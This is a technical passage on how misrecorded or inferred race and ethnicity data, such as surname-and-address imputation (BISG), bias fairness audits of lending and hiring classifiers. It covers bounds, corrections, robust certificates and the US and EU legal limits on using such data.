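For example, the form that enrols relatives of service members and retirees in military records does not ask for race, and about 63% of these relatives have no entry. The records list 55% of Black relatives as Black and only 13% of Hispanic relatives as Hispanic. The entries that do exist are more accurate, since 89% of the relatives recorded as Black and all of those recorded as Hispanic gave the same answer themselves. The military asks service members and retirees for their race when they join, and their records identify at least 80% of each large group but only 62% of American Indians and Alaska Natives. *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects'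 Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* summarises an earlier comparison with a similar pattern, in which two Veterans Affairs sources agreed for over 90% of Black and White patients but only 23% of Native Americans.

Health care staff who are uncomfortable asking patients about race may record their own best assessment instead, Freed and colleagues explain. Where clerks judged race by sight or had no standard question, the records undercounted some groups, overcounted others and used the category "other" too often, according to *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*.

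Freed and colleagues asked the parents of 4,333 children at three Michigan health systems for their child's race and compared the answers with the medical records. The exact categories matched for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the system. After the researchers merged the categories into five or six broad groups, 79% to 88% matched.

Their tables also show the direction of the errors. Parents identified 1,464 children as Black, and the records listed 53 of them, or 3.6%, as White. Parents identified 2,211 children as White, and the records listed only 3 of them as Black. Part of this imbalance arises because the researchers counted a child as Black if the parent ticked both Black and White, so a record that listed only White counted as an error. At one of the systems, the records also listed 33 of 51 Middle Eastern children as White.

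Blank entries and entries of "other" were more common than outright mistakes. Across the three systems, they affected similar shares of Black children (9%) and White children (10%). But at one system they affected 23% of Black children and 13% of White children, and at another 7% and 21%. An auditor who dropped these children would lose a larger share of Black patients at the first system and a larger share of White patients at the second.

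Published error rates are therefore a poor substitute for checking the file at hand. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* advises against using Florida's overall accuracy figures to judge any one hospital, because accuracy varied so much between hospitals.

### Inference from name and address

If a file has no group column, an auditor can estimate one. The most common method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which takes three steps:

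1. Look up the surname in census tables to find what share of the people who have it belong to each group.
2. Multiply each share by the fraction of that group's whole population that lives in the person's census block, a small area such as a city block.
3. Divide the results by their sum, so that they become probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two groups, and 75% of people with a certain surname are White and 25% are Black. An applicant with this surname lives in a block that is home to one in a million of the country's White people and six in a million of its Black people. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its figure for the block gives 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for White and 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for Black, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.5 / (0.75 + 1.5) = 67%. If the block were instead home to four in a million of the country's White people and one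 in a million of its Black people, the probability would be 8%.

The auditor can keep the probabilities or assign each person to the most likely group. Assignment would classify every applicant with this surname in the second block as White, including those who are Black. It would therefore disproportionately miss Black applicants in mostly White areas, whose incomes and approval rates may differ from those of other Black applicants.

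Files that look like ordinary records can also contain inferred groups. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Receipt of Nonpharmacologic Care* explains that researchers studying Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, often use a race code that combines Social Security data with an algorithm's inferences from names and locations.

Voter files can be used to check race predictions based on names and addresses, because several states ask people for their race when they register. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) reports that predictions from surname and address were wrong for 15.1% of North Carolina voters. Adding first and middle names reduced this to 10.0%. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) used data on more than 38 million voters in six southern states to test a version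 of BISG that adds first names.

The table shows the share of each group that the different sources identify correctly. A blank record counts as a miss.

| Source of the group | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military records, service members and retirees | 93% | 90% | 80% | 84% (with Pacific Islanders) |
| Military records, relatives | 35% | 55% | 13% | 28% (with Pacific Islanders) |
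| Medical records, three Michigan systems | 77–96% | 71–91% | 33–81% | 44–79% |
| Surname and address, North Carolina voters | 93% | 71% | 70% | – |
| Surname, first name and address, men in six states | 92% | 76% | 86% | 65% |
| Surname, first name and address, women in six states | 91% | 78% | 79% | 55% |

In North Carolina, the method misses 7.5% of White voters, 29% of Black voters and 30% of Hispanic voters. The overall error rate is low because so many voters are White, so it understates the errors for Black and Hispanic voters.

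BISG is less accurate for Hispanic and Asian women because it assumes that a surname reflects its holder's own background, which fails when a woman takes the surname of a husband from another group. Dasanaike used old North Carolina voter files to find women who had changed their surname and now shared a surname and address with a man of another race. Their current surnames indicated the right group for only 10.9% of the Hispanic women and 13.5% of the Asian women, compared with 50.6% and 40.1% for their earlier surnames.

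In the six states, women who share the surname of a partner of another race make up 13% of Asian women. Leaving them out cuts the difference in accuracy between Asian men and women from 9.6 to 4.9 percentage points, so married names explain about half of it. These women also differ politically from other Asian women, so a method designed to correct for uncertain group membership still nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in party support among Asian voters. A lender would have the same problem if these women differed in income or credit history, which voter files do not record.

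These results may not carry over to loan applicants. Decter-Frain (2022), in *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?*, compared BISG with machine learning models on voter files from four states. The models classified individuals more accurately than BISG, but every method's accuracy varied substantially from state to state. Decter-Frain recommends that researchers validate their method on the population they are studying. Voter files are also an imperfect standard. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) finds that their racial make-up differs from survey estimates for registered voters, partly because some people leave the race question blank.

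### What the law allows auditors to use

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people, or how it scores them, by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. According to the text of the law on intro.nyc, the categories are those that employers already use in reports to the federal government.

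The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, prohibits imputed or inferred group data in its official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). This rules out BISG. Auditors must use data that employers collected while using the tool, and they may combine data from several employers. If there is too little of this data for a statistically significant audit, they may use test data instead. DCWP sets no standards for test data, but the published summary must explain where the data came from.

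The ban prevents wrong guesses but leaves some people's categories blank. Auditors exclude these people from the calculations, but DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires the audit to state how many were excluded. The guidance sets no minimum response rate, so an audit can comply even if most applicants did not answer. It also lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in many places would include Native Americans.

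The guidance allows the company that sells a tool to coordinate the collection of data for the tool's audit, but that company has an interest in the result.

The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The enforcing agency has since gained staff and money, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

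In the European Union, the obstacle is data protection law, which restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not special categories, so an audit that compares men with women does not need a special exemption. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally contained an exemption for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market under their own name.

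The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package to simplify the rules, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Article 4a extends the exemption to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. A bank that bought its credit model from another company can now use the exemption. The processing must still be strictly necessary. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies had recommended keeping this condition, as the National Law Review reported.

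The exemption permits bias checks but does not require them. For high-risk systems such as credit scoring, the same regulation postponed the separate duty to examine data for bias until 2 December 2027.

Several conditions affect how far an auditor can verify the records. The organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so a later auditor may be unable to check the group records behind an old certificate. It must also keep the data from being "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". Read literally, this seems to stop a bank from giving applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor, who might then have to rely on the bank's own calculations.

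### The benchmark datasets

The datasets that researchers use to test robust fairness methods have the same variety of sources. COMPAS, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, takes each defendant's race from the records of the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, so an entry may reflect an officer's judgement instead of the defendant's own answer. Adult comes from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey in which one person usually answers for the whole household, so some entries are a relative's description. Drug comes from an online survey in which people described themselves, and Arrhythmia takes each patient's sex from clinical data.

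Each of these files has only one entry for a person's group, with no second source to check it against. To test how well a method works when records are wrong, researchers therefore have to add the errors themselves.

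## What wrong group records do to the gap, the certificate and the test

The effect of wrong group records on the measured gap between two groups depends mostly on whether the people with wrong records receive different decisions from the rest of their true group. If they don't, the measured gap is too small by a factor that follows from the error rates. Otherwise it can be too small, too large or in the wrong group's favour, so two files with the same number of wrong records can produce errors in opposite directions.

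### Errors unrelated to the decision

Let r₀ and r₁ be the true approval rates of the two groups. Of the people the file lists in group 0, a share a belong to group 1, and of those it lists in group 1, a share b belong to group 0. Assume that the people in the wrong column have the same approval rate as everyone else in their true group. The rates an auditor calculates from the file are then

listed in group 0: (1 − a) r₀ + a r₁

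listed in group 1: b r₀ + (1 − b) r₁

and subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap.

If a and b are both 0.1, a true gap of 0.25 is measured as 0.20, and an auditor with a tolerance of 0.22 passes a classifier that should fail. If a + b = 1, both recorded groups contain the same mix of people and the measured gap is always zero.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* for demographic parity and for equal opportunity, where a and b are shares of the listed repayers. The assumption is demanding, as one of their motivating examples shows. Some survey respondents hide their group because they fear discrimination, and those with the most to fear may be the ones the classifier refuses most often.

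The shares a and b are fractions of the people listed in each group, whereas studies of records usually report errors as fractions of the people who belong to each group. Suppose a file covers 900 people from a majority and 100 from a minority, and 5% of each are listed in the wrong group. The file then lists 140 people in the minority, of whom 45, or 32%, belong to the majority. Of the 860 people listed in the majority, 5, or about 1%, belong to the minority. The factor is 1 − 0.32 − 0.01 = 0.67, so a 5% error rate reduces the measured gap by a third.

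With three or more groups, even errors of this kind can exaggerate a gap. Suppose the true approval rates are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20. If a tenth of the people listed in the second group belong to the third, the second group's measured rate drops to 0.56, and its measured gap from the first group is 0.14 instead of 0.10.

When wrong group records understate the measured gap, the certificate understates the worst-case gap too. The worst-case gap is the measured gap plus an allowance for people near the threshold, and wrong records need not shrink that allowance. When no applicant may move by more than a fixed amount, the allowance depends only on the share of each group within that distance of the threshold. If the shares are equal and the errors are unrelated to income, mixing the groups leaves the allowance unchanged. With an allowance of 0.06, the worst-case gap computed from the file is 0.20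 + 0.06 = 0.26, but the correct figure is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. An audit with a tolerance of 0.30 would therefore wrongly certify the classifier.

### The loss of test power

The number of people a test needs is proportional to the variance of the data divided by the square of the gap. Errors unrelated to the decision barely change the variance, so the required sample grows by about

1 / (1 − a − b)².

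With a = b = 0.1 this is 1/0.64, or 1.56 times as many people. In the minority example the true increase is about 1.7 times, less than the 2.2 times given by the squared factor alone, because the file lists 140 people in the minority instead of 100 and the rate for a larger group is less noisy.

For the bank, when the true equal opportunity gap was 0.04, the test rejected fairness 22% of the time with 1,000 applicants and 96% of the time with 10,000. If a tenth of the repayers listed in each group actually belong to the other group, these rejection rates fall to about 16% and 85%. The projection distance is proportional to the gap squared when the gap is small, so it falls to about 64% of its correct value. The sample then looks closer to fairness than it is.

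These errors do not add false alarms to a test of no gap. If the two groups' true rates are equal, any mixture of the groups has that same rate, so the test still rejects 5% of the time.

A test against a tolerance is less safe. If wrong group records make a true gap of 0.25 appear to be 0.20, an auditor with a large enough sample will wrongly conclude that the gap is below 0.22, and more data will make the evidence for that conclusion look stronger.

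### Errors related to the decision

Now suppose each group has 100 members, 60 of them approved, so the true gap is zero. The file lists ten approved members of group 1 in group 0 and ten refused members of group 0 in group 1. The measured rates are then 0.70 for group 0 and 0.50 for group 1. The gap of 0.20 is nearly three standard errors from zero, so the test rejects a fair classifier. Mistakes in the other direction would reduce a real gap of 0.20 to a measured gap of zero. In both cases a tenth of each group is recorded wrongly, as in the earlier example where a gap of 0.25 was measured as 0.20.

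This can easily happen when someone infers the group from information that also predicts the decision. US regulators used race inferred from names and addresses in a case that led to a $98 million penalty against a car lender. Later comparisons on data with known race suggested that the method exaggerated gaps. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, set out to explain why.

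Their first example has two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 members of the advantaged group and 30 of the disadvantaged group, and the lender approves all of them. The poorer one has 30 and 70, and the lender refuses all of them. The true gap is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. An auditor who assigns everyone to the larger group in their neighbourhood gets approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 1.00. This method assigns 30% of each group to the wrong group. If those errors had been unrelated to the decision, the measured gap would have been 0.40 × (1 − 0.30 − 0.30) = 0.16.

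In their second example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of that group and 70% of the other in the richer area, and 30% and 20% in the poorer one. The disadvantaged group still has the lower rate overall, because more of its members live in the poorer area. The true gap is 0.10, but assigning people to groups by neighbourhood makes it 0.46. Part of the exaggeration again comes from the difference between areas, and the rest from the differences within them. Members of the disadvantaged group who live in the richer area are counted as advantaged, and they are approved more often than the advantaged people who live there.

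Chen, Kallus and colleagues then checked both effects on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include applicants' self-reported race. They inferred race only from the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract, and assigned an applicant to a group only if that group's share of the tract exceeded a threshold. This method got the approval rate of White applicants roughly right but understated the rates of Black and Hispanic applicants, so it exaggerated the gap between White applicants and each of the other two groups. This happened mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants were approved less often in tracts where their own group predominated than elsewhere.

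The exaggeration tended to grow with the threshold. The method left 6.5% of applicants unclassified at a threshold of 0.5 and 63% at 0.9. An auditor without the true records cannot tell which threshold gives the closest estimate.

The alternative is to count each person partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities. In the two neighbourhood examples this gives gaps of 0.40, which is exact, and 0.18, which is too large. On the mortgage data it understated the gaps. Everyone in a tract has the same probabilities, so the calculation leaves out differences between groups within a tract. In most tracts, White applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

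### Newer evidence

The mortgage analysis used only location. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a method that also uses first names and surnames, on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area, then compared each group's average premium with that of White voters.

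To isolate the effect of unrelated errors, they replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's true group and repeated the comparison with inferred groups. The table shows how many more dollars a month each group pays than White voters.

| Group | Stated race | Inferred race, group averages only | Inferred race, actual premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
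| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

The middle column agrees well with the attenuation formula. Among people the method classed as Black or White, a = 0.23 and b = 0.11, so the two-group formula gives 0.66 × 2.66 = 1.76 for the Black–White gap. The small remaining difference comes from members of other groups in both columns.

With actual premiums, however, the Black–White gap comes out 29% too large. The method draws on the racial make-up of a voter's area, and premiums also vary by area, so its errors are correlated with premiums. Controlling for age, sex, and the area's income, poverty and unemployment doesn't remove the problem, as the gap is then $1.74 with stated race and $2.27 with inferred race. Without controls, the method understates the Hispanic and Asian gaps for the same voters, so an auditor could not correct all three gaps with one rule.

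These errors may differ in size at a real insurer. In this dataset, two neighbours of the same age and sex always have the same premium, so the outcome is more closely tied to location than it would be with individual prices.

Inferred race can also make a gap look much smaller. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites a study of small-business loan applications on the online marketplace Lendio. The approval gap was 2.3 percentage points when race was inferred from images, but 1.4 points when race probabilities were based on surnames and addresses. The image-based figure also relies on inferred race, so the comparison does not establish the true gap.

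Fisher and colleagues also simulated samples of 100 to 50,000 applicants. As the samples grew, the estimates based on thresholds, on the most likely group and on weighting all converged to wrong values. A larger sample therefore narrows the confidence interval around such an estimate without moving it closer to the true value.

### A certificate that misses a larger gap

A file of 20 applicants shows what a certificate can miss. The file lists ten people in each group, and the bank approves five in group 0 and six in group 1, so the demographic parity gap is 0.10 in group 1's favour. One refused applicant in group 1 is 100 dollars below the threshold, and everyone else is at least 300 dollars from it.

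With q = 1, moving that one applicant across the threshold shifts income by an average of 100/20 = 5 dollars per applicant, or 0.005 if the file records income in thousands. At a radius of 0.005, the worst-case gap is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, so the classifier gets its certificate if the tolerance is 0.20.

Two of the group records are wrong, though. One approved applicant listed in group 0 belongs to group 1, and one refused applicant listed in group 1 belongs to group 0. The true counts are four approvals out of ten in group 0 and seven out of ten in group 1, so the true gap is 0.30. This is 1.5 times the certified maximum, although nobody's income has changed. If the refused applicant near the threshold is listed in the correct group, a shift of 5 dollars per applicant could raise the gap to 0.40.

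If the approved applicant would repay and the refused one would default, correcting the two records replaces a repayer with a defaulter in group 0 and a defaulter with a repayer in group 1. The shares of all four combinations of group and label therefore change. If the distance gives infinite weight to changes in group and label, the corrected file is infinitely far from the recorded one, so no finite radius includes it.

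If both applicants would repay, or if the auditor drops the labels, the two mistakes balance and the distance is finite. With incomes 4,000 dollars apart, the distance can still reach 2 × 4,000/20 = 400 dollars per applicant, 80 times the radius of the certificate.

A larger radius may still give a worst-case gap above 0.30. If the next applicant whose move would widen the gap is 300 dollars from the threshold, the worst-case gap reaches 0.30 at a radius of (100 + 300)/20 = 20 dollars. If that applicant is 5,000 dollars from the threshold, the radius has to be 255 dollars. The two wrong records are the same in both cases, but the radius at which the bound covers them depends on how many people are near the threshold, so an auditor can't choose a radius that allows for a given error rate.

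### A bound for any pattern of errors

A different measure of distance does give a general limit. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Let TV₀ be this distance between the true members of group 0 and the people listed in it, and TV₁ the same for group 1. Then

|true gap − measured gap| ≤ TV₀ + TV₁.

Approval is an event, so group 0's true and measured approval rates differ by at most TV₀, and group 1's by at most TV₁. The gap is the difference between the two groups' rates, so its error is at most TV₀ + TV₁.

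In the file of 20, nine of the ten people listed in each group truly belong to it, so both distances are 0.1. The bound allows an error of 0.2, which is exactly the difference between 0.10 and 0.30. No smaller bound is possible without more information about the errors in the group records.

An auditor can put an upper bound on these distances by counting people. If a group has n true members and m listed members, and k people are in both sets, the distance is at most 1 − k/max(n, m). This bound is the larger of the share of true members who are not listed in the group and the share of listed members who belong to another group.

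Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, prove a closely related result for any number of groups. Let u(X, Y) be a function whose values differ by at most 1, and call a classifier fair to a group if the group's average of u is at most zero. For demographic parity, u is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, minus the approval rate in the whole population. Their Theorem 1 has two conditions:

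- the average of u is at most zero in every listed group
- for every group j, the total variation distance between its true and listed members is at most γⱼ.

The average of u in each true group j is then at most γⱼ. The theorem compares each group with the whole population, so each group's limit includes only one distance, whereas a gap between two groups involves both groups' distances.

Their Lemma 1 also shows that if a group's true and listed shares of the population are equal, its distance is at most the probability that the file misplaces a true member. *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (2024) uses the same bound and acknowledges that it should be looser when the shares differ, but says the effect is small enough to ignore. The effect can be large, however. If a file lists all 100 members of a group correctly but adds 100 outsiders, it misplaces no true member,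 so the bound would be 0, but the distance can be 0.5.

The North Carolina data show how wide the bound can be. The method missed 35% of Black voters, and 26% of the people it classed as Black were not. For White voters the figures were 9% and 14%. Taking the larger figure for each group gives 0.35 + 0.14 = 0.49, so if the measured approval gap is 0.10, the true gap could be as large as 0.59, or as large as 0.39 in the other group's favour.

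When few group records are wrong, the bound on the gap can be narrow and still decide the audit's outcome. The bank approved 320 of 400 repayers listed in group 0 and 190 of 250 listed in group 1. If three refused repayers listed in group 0 belong to group 1, and three approved repayers listed in group 1 belong to group 0, the true rates are 323/400 and 187/250. These six errors among 650 records raise the equal opportunity gap from 0.04 to about 0.06, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05.

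For equal opportunity, the auditor has to measure the distances among repayers only. Five outsiders in a listed group of 100 are 5% of the group, but if the group has only 20 listed repayers and all five outsiders are among them, they are 25% of those repayers.

### Wrong outcome labels

Unlike demographic parity, equal opportunity depends on outcome labels. If some listed repayers would default, the measured true positive rate mixes the true and false positive rates. Suppose a classifier approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, but a tenth of group 1's listed repayers are defaulters and the other group's labels are correct. Group 1's measured rate is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74, so a fair classifier appears to have a gap of 0.06.

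Label errors that are unrelated to the decision can still create an equal opportunity gap if they are more common in one group than in the other. Group errors unrelated to the decision cannot do this when there are only two groups. Ehyaei and colleagues assign an infinite transport cost to changing the label as well as the group, so the trusted ball doesn't allow for label errors either.

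## Bounds that do not fully trust the recorded group

When the cost of changing a group record is infinite, the ambiguity ball usually excludes the corrected version of the auditor's own file. The auditor can include that version by lowering the cost or by allowing a limited number of records to be wrong, or can use outside evidence about the errors instead of the ball. Some of the newest audit tests do not address this problem. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) presents tests for whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, but leaves unavailable sensitive attributes to future work.

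### A finite cost of changing a group

For any finite κ_A and κ_Y, Taskesen and colleagues compute the worst-case equal opportunity gap with a linear program. The program redistributes each person's weight over groups, labels and decisions. Moving weight costs

(distance to the decision boundary, if the decision changes) + κ_A (if the group changes) + κ_Y (if the label changes).

The program maximizes the amount by which one group's true positive rate exceeds the other's. The average cost may not exceed δ, and each combination of group and label must keep its share of the file. The auditor solves the program once for each direction of the gap and reports the larger result.

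Taskesen and colleagues write the program in its dual form, which has the same optimal value:

minimise δλ + Σ p_ay μ_ay + (1/N) Σ ν_i.

Here p_ay is the share of the file in group a with label y, μ_ay is the multiplier for the constraint that keeps that share fixed, and ν_i is the multiplier for person i. For every person and every option, ν_i + μ_ay + λ × cost must be at least the amount that option adds to the gap. λ is the rate at which the worst-case gap grows with the radius.

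In the file of 20 applicants, the recorded demographic parity gap is 0.10, but two wrong records hide a true gap of 0.30, which exceeds the certificate's bound of 0.20. Demographic parity ignores labels, so only the two group sizes stay fixed. Let κ_A be 0.05, or 50 dollars, and keep the radius at 0.005. Exchanging the groups of an approved applicant in group 0 and a refused applicant in group 1 uses 2 × 0.05 / 20 = 0.005, the whole radius, and raises the gap to 0.30. Using the radius instead to move the applicant 100 dollars below the threshold would raise the gap only to 0.20, so the worst case is 0.30 and the bound now covers the true gap.

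The bound does not cover wrong records and an income change together, because a single radius limits their combined size. If the two records are wrong and the applicant near the threshold also gets a raise, the gap is 0.40. Covering that case takes a radius of 0.01, but the program would then use the whole radius for a second exchange and return a bound of 0.50.

The ratio δ/κ_A is the largest share of records that can change group, here 0.005/0.05 = 10%. An auditor who believes that at most 1% of records have the wrong group could set κ_A to 100 times the radius δ. But if the auditor then doubles δ to allow for larger income changes, the share that can change group also doubles unless κ_A is doubled too. In their experiments on training classifiers, Taskesen and colleagues set both penalties to 0.5 and searched radii from 0.00005 to 0.5, which implies limits on changed groups ranging from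 one record in 10,000 to all records.

### A cap on wrong records

*Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto, 2021) sets a cap, γ, on the share of records whose group or label may change. It uses the Wasserstein distance with infinite q, in which no record may move by more than δ. With a finite κ_A alone, either no record's group can change (if κ_A is above δ) or every record's group can (if κ_A is at or below δ). If every group can change, the worst case in the file of 20 puts ten of the 11 approved applicants in group 1, for a gap of 0.90. Setting γ = 0 gives full trust in the recorded groups and labels, and γ = 1 removes the cap.

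To apply this to an existing classifier, the auditor first works out which decisions each person could receive within the distance left after subtracting the distance used by any change of group or label. The auditor then uses a linear program to choose which records to change, within the cap and without changing the share of records in each combination of group and label. Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto designed their models for training, but their duality result holds for any function of a record, including a person's contribution to the group gap.

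With δ = 100 dollars, κ_A = 50 dollars and a cap of 10%, the file of 20 has a worst-case gap of 0.40. One exchange of groups raises the gap to 0.30, and the applicant near the threshold adds 0.10. The two allowances no longer compete. The auditor could also set κ_A to zero and limit group changes with the cap alone, which avoids assigning a dollar value to a change of sex or race.

The cap has had little testing, since the experiments on real data assume absolute trust in groups and labels. It holds the recorded group-by-label shares fixed, as the finite-κ program does, but real errors often change them. If 1% of the bank's 1,000 records are wrong, five exchanges among repayers raise the equal opportunity gap from 0.04 to 325/400 − 185/250 = 0.07. But if all ten wrong records are of refused repayers listed in group 0 who belong to group 1, the gap is 320/390 − 190/260 = 0.09. To cover such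 one-way errors, the auditor has to repeat the calculation for other plausible shares.

### Intervals from a second dataset

An auditor may know how often the recorded group is wrong without knowing whose records are wrong. In the earlier file of 1,000 people, 860 are listed in the majority and 140 in the minority, but 5 of the 860 belong to the minority and 45 of the 140 belong to the majority. The error rates come from a second dataset, which contains recorded and true groups but no loan decisions. Suppose the bank approves 60% of the listed majority and 50% of the listed minority, so the recorded gap is 0.10.

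Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show how to find every gap consistent with two such datasets. Of the 140 people listed in the minority, 95 belong there and 70 have an approval. If all 70 refused people are true minority members, only 25 of the 95 have an approval. If all 70 approved people are true members, the number is 70. In general, if a share r of a listed group has an approval and a share p belongs to the minority, the share that meets both descriptions lies between

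max(0, r + p − 1) and min(r, p).

Applying this to both listed groups gives a true minority approval rate between 25% and 75%. The majority rate is 62% when the minority rate is 25%, and 57% when it is 75%, so the majority's advantage lies between −0.18 and 0.37. The total variation bound, which uses only the numbers of misplaced people, gives a wider range of −0.27 to 0.47.

Larger samples would give more precise estimates of r and p, but even unlimited data would not narrow the interval, because neither dataset contains both a person's true group and their decision. The interval shrinks to a point only if the shared information perfectly predicts the group or the decision, or if the auditor adds an assumption, such as that true group and decision are unrelated among people with the same recorded group. Kallus and colleagues consider assumptions of this kind too strong for most audits, because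 a surname and an address rarely capture everything that links race to a lending decision.

The shared information can be something other than a recorded group, and Kallus and colleagues also use surnames, locations and incomes. They derive similar intervals for true positive and true negative rates, and add confidence limits for sampling noise in both datasets.

Their mortgage study treated race as missing in 14,903 US loan applications from 2011 and 2012, although the applicants had reported it. They used county, income or both to connect these applications with the full set of comparable records. The intervals for the gap between each racial group and everyone else were wide, and all contained both the true gap and zero. Sampling noise was small, so most of the width came from the missing link between race and decision. A second study, of an algorithm for dosing the blood thinner warfarin,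 produced much narrower intervals when it used genetic information that predicted patients' race well.

*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to sources that disagree. A bank might know its applicants' savings and occupations, while a census table links occupation to ethnicity. If the share of each occupation differs between the two sources, the paper uses the census shares and takes only the distribution of savings within each occupation from the bank. It then lists many joint distributions that fit the combined data and computes the gap of a fixed classifier under each.

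In 25,000 simulated audits, 24,000 of which used sources that disagreed, the range of possible gaps always contained the true one. The average of the possible gaps, also proposed as an estimate, was nearly unbiased, with a mean error of −0.002, but individual errors had a spread of about 0.15. That is too large for an audit with a tolerance of 0.05 or 0.10, so the range is more useful. The experiments cover only three yes-or-no variables, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. For demographic parity, the gap is linear in the joint distribution once the census shares are fixed, so an auditor could find the two ends of the range with a linear program instead of listing distributions one by one.

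Other methods need less detail about the errors. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) describes a method by Bharti, Yi and Sulam that bounds the equalised odds gaps using the proxy's error rate and the classifier's error rates in the inferred groups.

### Correction by known error rates

If the errors are unrelated to the decision, the auditor can undo the attenuation by dividing the recorded gap by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the shares of people in each listed group who belong to the other group. For the file of 1,000, this gives 0.10 / (1 − 0.006 − 0.321) = 0.15. An auditor who only needs a pass or fail can instead multiply the tolerance by 1 − a − b. With a = b = 0.1, a tolerance of 0.22 becomes 0.176, and a recorded gap of 0.20 correctly fails.

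The corrected gap depends on error rates that the auditor has probably estimated. It would be 0.13 if 25% of the people listed in the minority did not belong to it, and 0.17 if 40% did not. The closer a + b is to 1, the more a small mistake in either rate changes the corrected gap.

With several groups, the correction can be accurate for one comparison and poor for another. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) reports a related problem in an audit of the Adult census income dataset. The audit treats race as unobserved and uses inferred probabilities instead. For the contrast between groups that the proxy identified best, the estimate was 0.034 (standard error 0.017), compared with 0.028 from recorded race. For two other contrasts, the proxy was much less informative and the estimates differed sharply from those based on recorded race.

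More seriously, the correction can make an estimate worse when errors in group assignment are related to the decision. The lender in the earlier example approves everyone in a richer neighbourhood and nobody in a poorer one. The true gap is 0.40, but assigning people to the larger group in their neighbourhood gives an estimate of 1.00. Members of the other group make up 30% of each inferred group, so the correction divides 1.00 by 0.40 (1 − 0.30 − 0.30) and gives 2.50, although no gap can exceed 1. The auditor therefore needs evidence of how the errors relate to decisions, in addition to the error rates.

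### Checking a sample of the records

The most useful evidence comes from verifying the true group of some people in the audit file, because the auditor already has their decisions.

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) combines a small verified subset with estimated group probabilities for everyone else. It uses the probabilities to estimate the gap between groups in two ways. The weighted estimate counts each person partly in each group. The regression estimate is the slope from regressing the decision on the probability of belonging to a group.

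In the file of 1,000, a person listed in the minority has a 68% chance of belonging to it, and a person listed in the majority has a 0.6% chance. The weighted estimate of the majority's advantage is 0.09. The regression estimate is 0.15, the same as the error-rate correction. The true gap lies between them if two things hold on average:

- Among people with the same recorded group, the bank approves true minority members less often than true majority members.
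- Among people with the same true group, the bank approves those listed in the minority less often than those listed in the majority.

The auditor can check both relationships on the verified subset. They cannot both be reversed in this file, because the true gap would then have to be both below 0.09 and above 0.15.

If only the first relationship holds, the true gap is above 0.15, and if only the second holds, it is below 0.09. On voter registration data, the bounds of Elzayn and colleagues were up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods.

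The table compares the methods on this file.

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the recorded gap | Majority's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation bound | Number of people misplaced in each direction | −0.27 to 0.47 |
| Data-combination interval | Error rates and approval rates for each listed group | −0.18 to 0.37 |
| Weighted and regression estimates | The same, and the direction of two relationships | 0.09 to 0.15 |
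| Error-rate correction | Error rates, and errors unrelated to decisions | 0.15 |

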